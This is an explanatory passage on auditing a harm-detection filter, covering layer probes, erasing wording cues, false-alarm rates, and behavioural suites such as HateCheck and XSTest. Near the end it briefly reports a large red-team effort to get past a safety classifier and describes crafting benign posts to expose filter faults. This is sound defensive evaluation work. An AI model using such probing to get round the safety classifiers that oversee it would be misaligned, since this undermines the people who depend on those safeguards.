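A probe that reads layers 0 and 8 together scores 85%, while one that reads only the word vectors at layer 0 scores 58%, so layer 8 adds 27 points. When labels are shuffled among posts that contain the same trigger word, the probes score close to 50%. On an equal mix of the four kinds of post, the filter's own decisions are 74% accurate, so its hidden states seem to contain information about harm that it doesn't fully use in its decisions. The auditor should also compare AUROC, because a badly chosen threshold could explain some of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the filter's.

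The auditor also needs to look at false-alarm rates. On a platform with a million harmless posts a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 wrongly flagged posts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored their classifiers only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, where two filters with the same AUROC can perform very differently.

In the fourth step, the auditor erases information about alarming wording from layer 8, using the balanced posts so that the procedure doesn't remove meaning as well. The effect of wording drops from 45 to 16 points, while the effect of meaning hardly changes (from 48 to 50). Erasing the same number of random directions changes almost nothing. This is good evidence that the filter's decisions depend on information about wording at that layer.

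In the last step, the auditor tests a second filter, a decoder with 32 layers. Its effects are 80 points for meaning and 14 for wording, so it is much better than the first. Its probe for harm reaches 84% accuracy at layer 10, a relative depth of 0.31, whereas the first filter's probe reached the same accuracy at 0.67. An auditor who preferred the filter whose probe accuracy rose later would have chosen the worse filter.

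### Which results would change the verdict

The auditor would report that the first filter relies heavily on alarming words and recommend retraining its last layers on posts where wording and meaning conflict.

| Different result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The filter flags 5% of harmless posts with alarming wording and 92% of harmful posts with mild wording | The filter passes the test for these cues, whatever its profile looks like |
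| The word-count classifier scores 80% | The probing data are unsuitable, and the auditor has to write new posts before using the probes |
| The probe for harm stays near 58% at every layer | The fault is the same, but retraining the last layers will probably not be enough |
| Erasing wording changes no decisions | The test is inconclusive, because another layer or direction may hold a copy |
| The probe for harm reaches 84% at layer 2 | The verdict and the recommendation stay the same |

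In this example, the height of the curve for harm affects the recommended repair because it indicates whether the classifier already encodes information about harm. The layer where the curve rises affects neither the verdict nor the recommendation. It would matter to a developer who wanted to replace the filter with a probe and avoid running the later layers.

### Would behavioural tests be enough?

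Behavioural test suites can do the first step alone. HateCheck groups short posts by what they test, such as slurs quoted in order to condemn them. XSTest does something similar with safe and unsafe prompts. Both work on closed filters, and each item needs only one run. A failure is also easy to explain to a platform, which can read the post its filter got wrong.

A depth profile takes little extra computation. In the example, the hidden states at the input embedding and 12 layers contain 2,000 × 13 × 768 numbers, or about 80 megabytes. Five-fold testing requires fitting 65 probes for each property. Most of the effort goes into getting access to the filter and having people write and label 2,000 balanced posts.

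Behavioural tests can also detect a reliance on wording, without access to hidden states. Shen and colleagues tested Perspective on texts that language models had written about identity groups. On texts that human annotators considered free of hate, its accuracy was 0.815 for those by GPT-3.5 and 0.463 for those by GPT-4. Profanity occurred in 17% of these GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of these GPT-4 texts, which Shen and colleagues give as one reason for the drop.

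Their figures fit an even simpler rule, which is to flag every text with profanity and no others. A filter using that rule would have had accuracies of 0.83 and 0.47, almost the same as Perspective's. Only the totals match, so this doesn't prove that the flagged texts were the ones with profanity, and GPT-4's texts were also less natural and more varied in vocabulary. An auditor could settle the question by sending the same sentences with and without the swear words, as long as the service is still running.

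A stronger argument for considering only behaviour is that a filter affects users solely through its decisions. If two filters gave the same label to every possible post, a difference in their depth profiles would affect no one. On this argument, internal evidence is useful only if it helps predict untested decisions.

But most possible decisions remain untested. If a filter flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true error rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 1.2%, by the usual 95% bound of 3 divided by the number of tests. That bound doesn't cover types of wording that the suite leaves out. Searching for rare failures by hand also takes a lot of time. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and they found one serious vulnerability.

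Internal evidence can suggest where to look for faults. For example, one of the features behind Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe responds to derogatory remarks about a person's intelligence or sanity. If an auditor found such a feature in a deployed filter, they could write harmless posts that might trigger it, such as "This deadline is insane" or "I was an idiot to sell that bike". If the filter flagged them, that would be a fault that a general test suite might miss. If it allowed them all, the feature alone would not be a fault, just as the word-overlap cue was not one in Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models.
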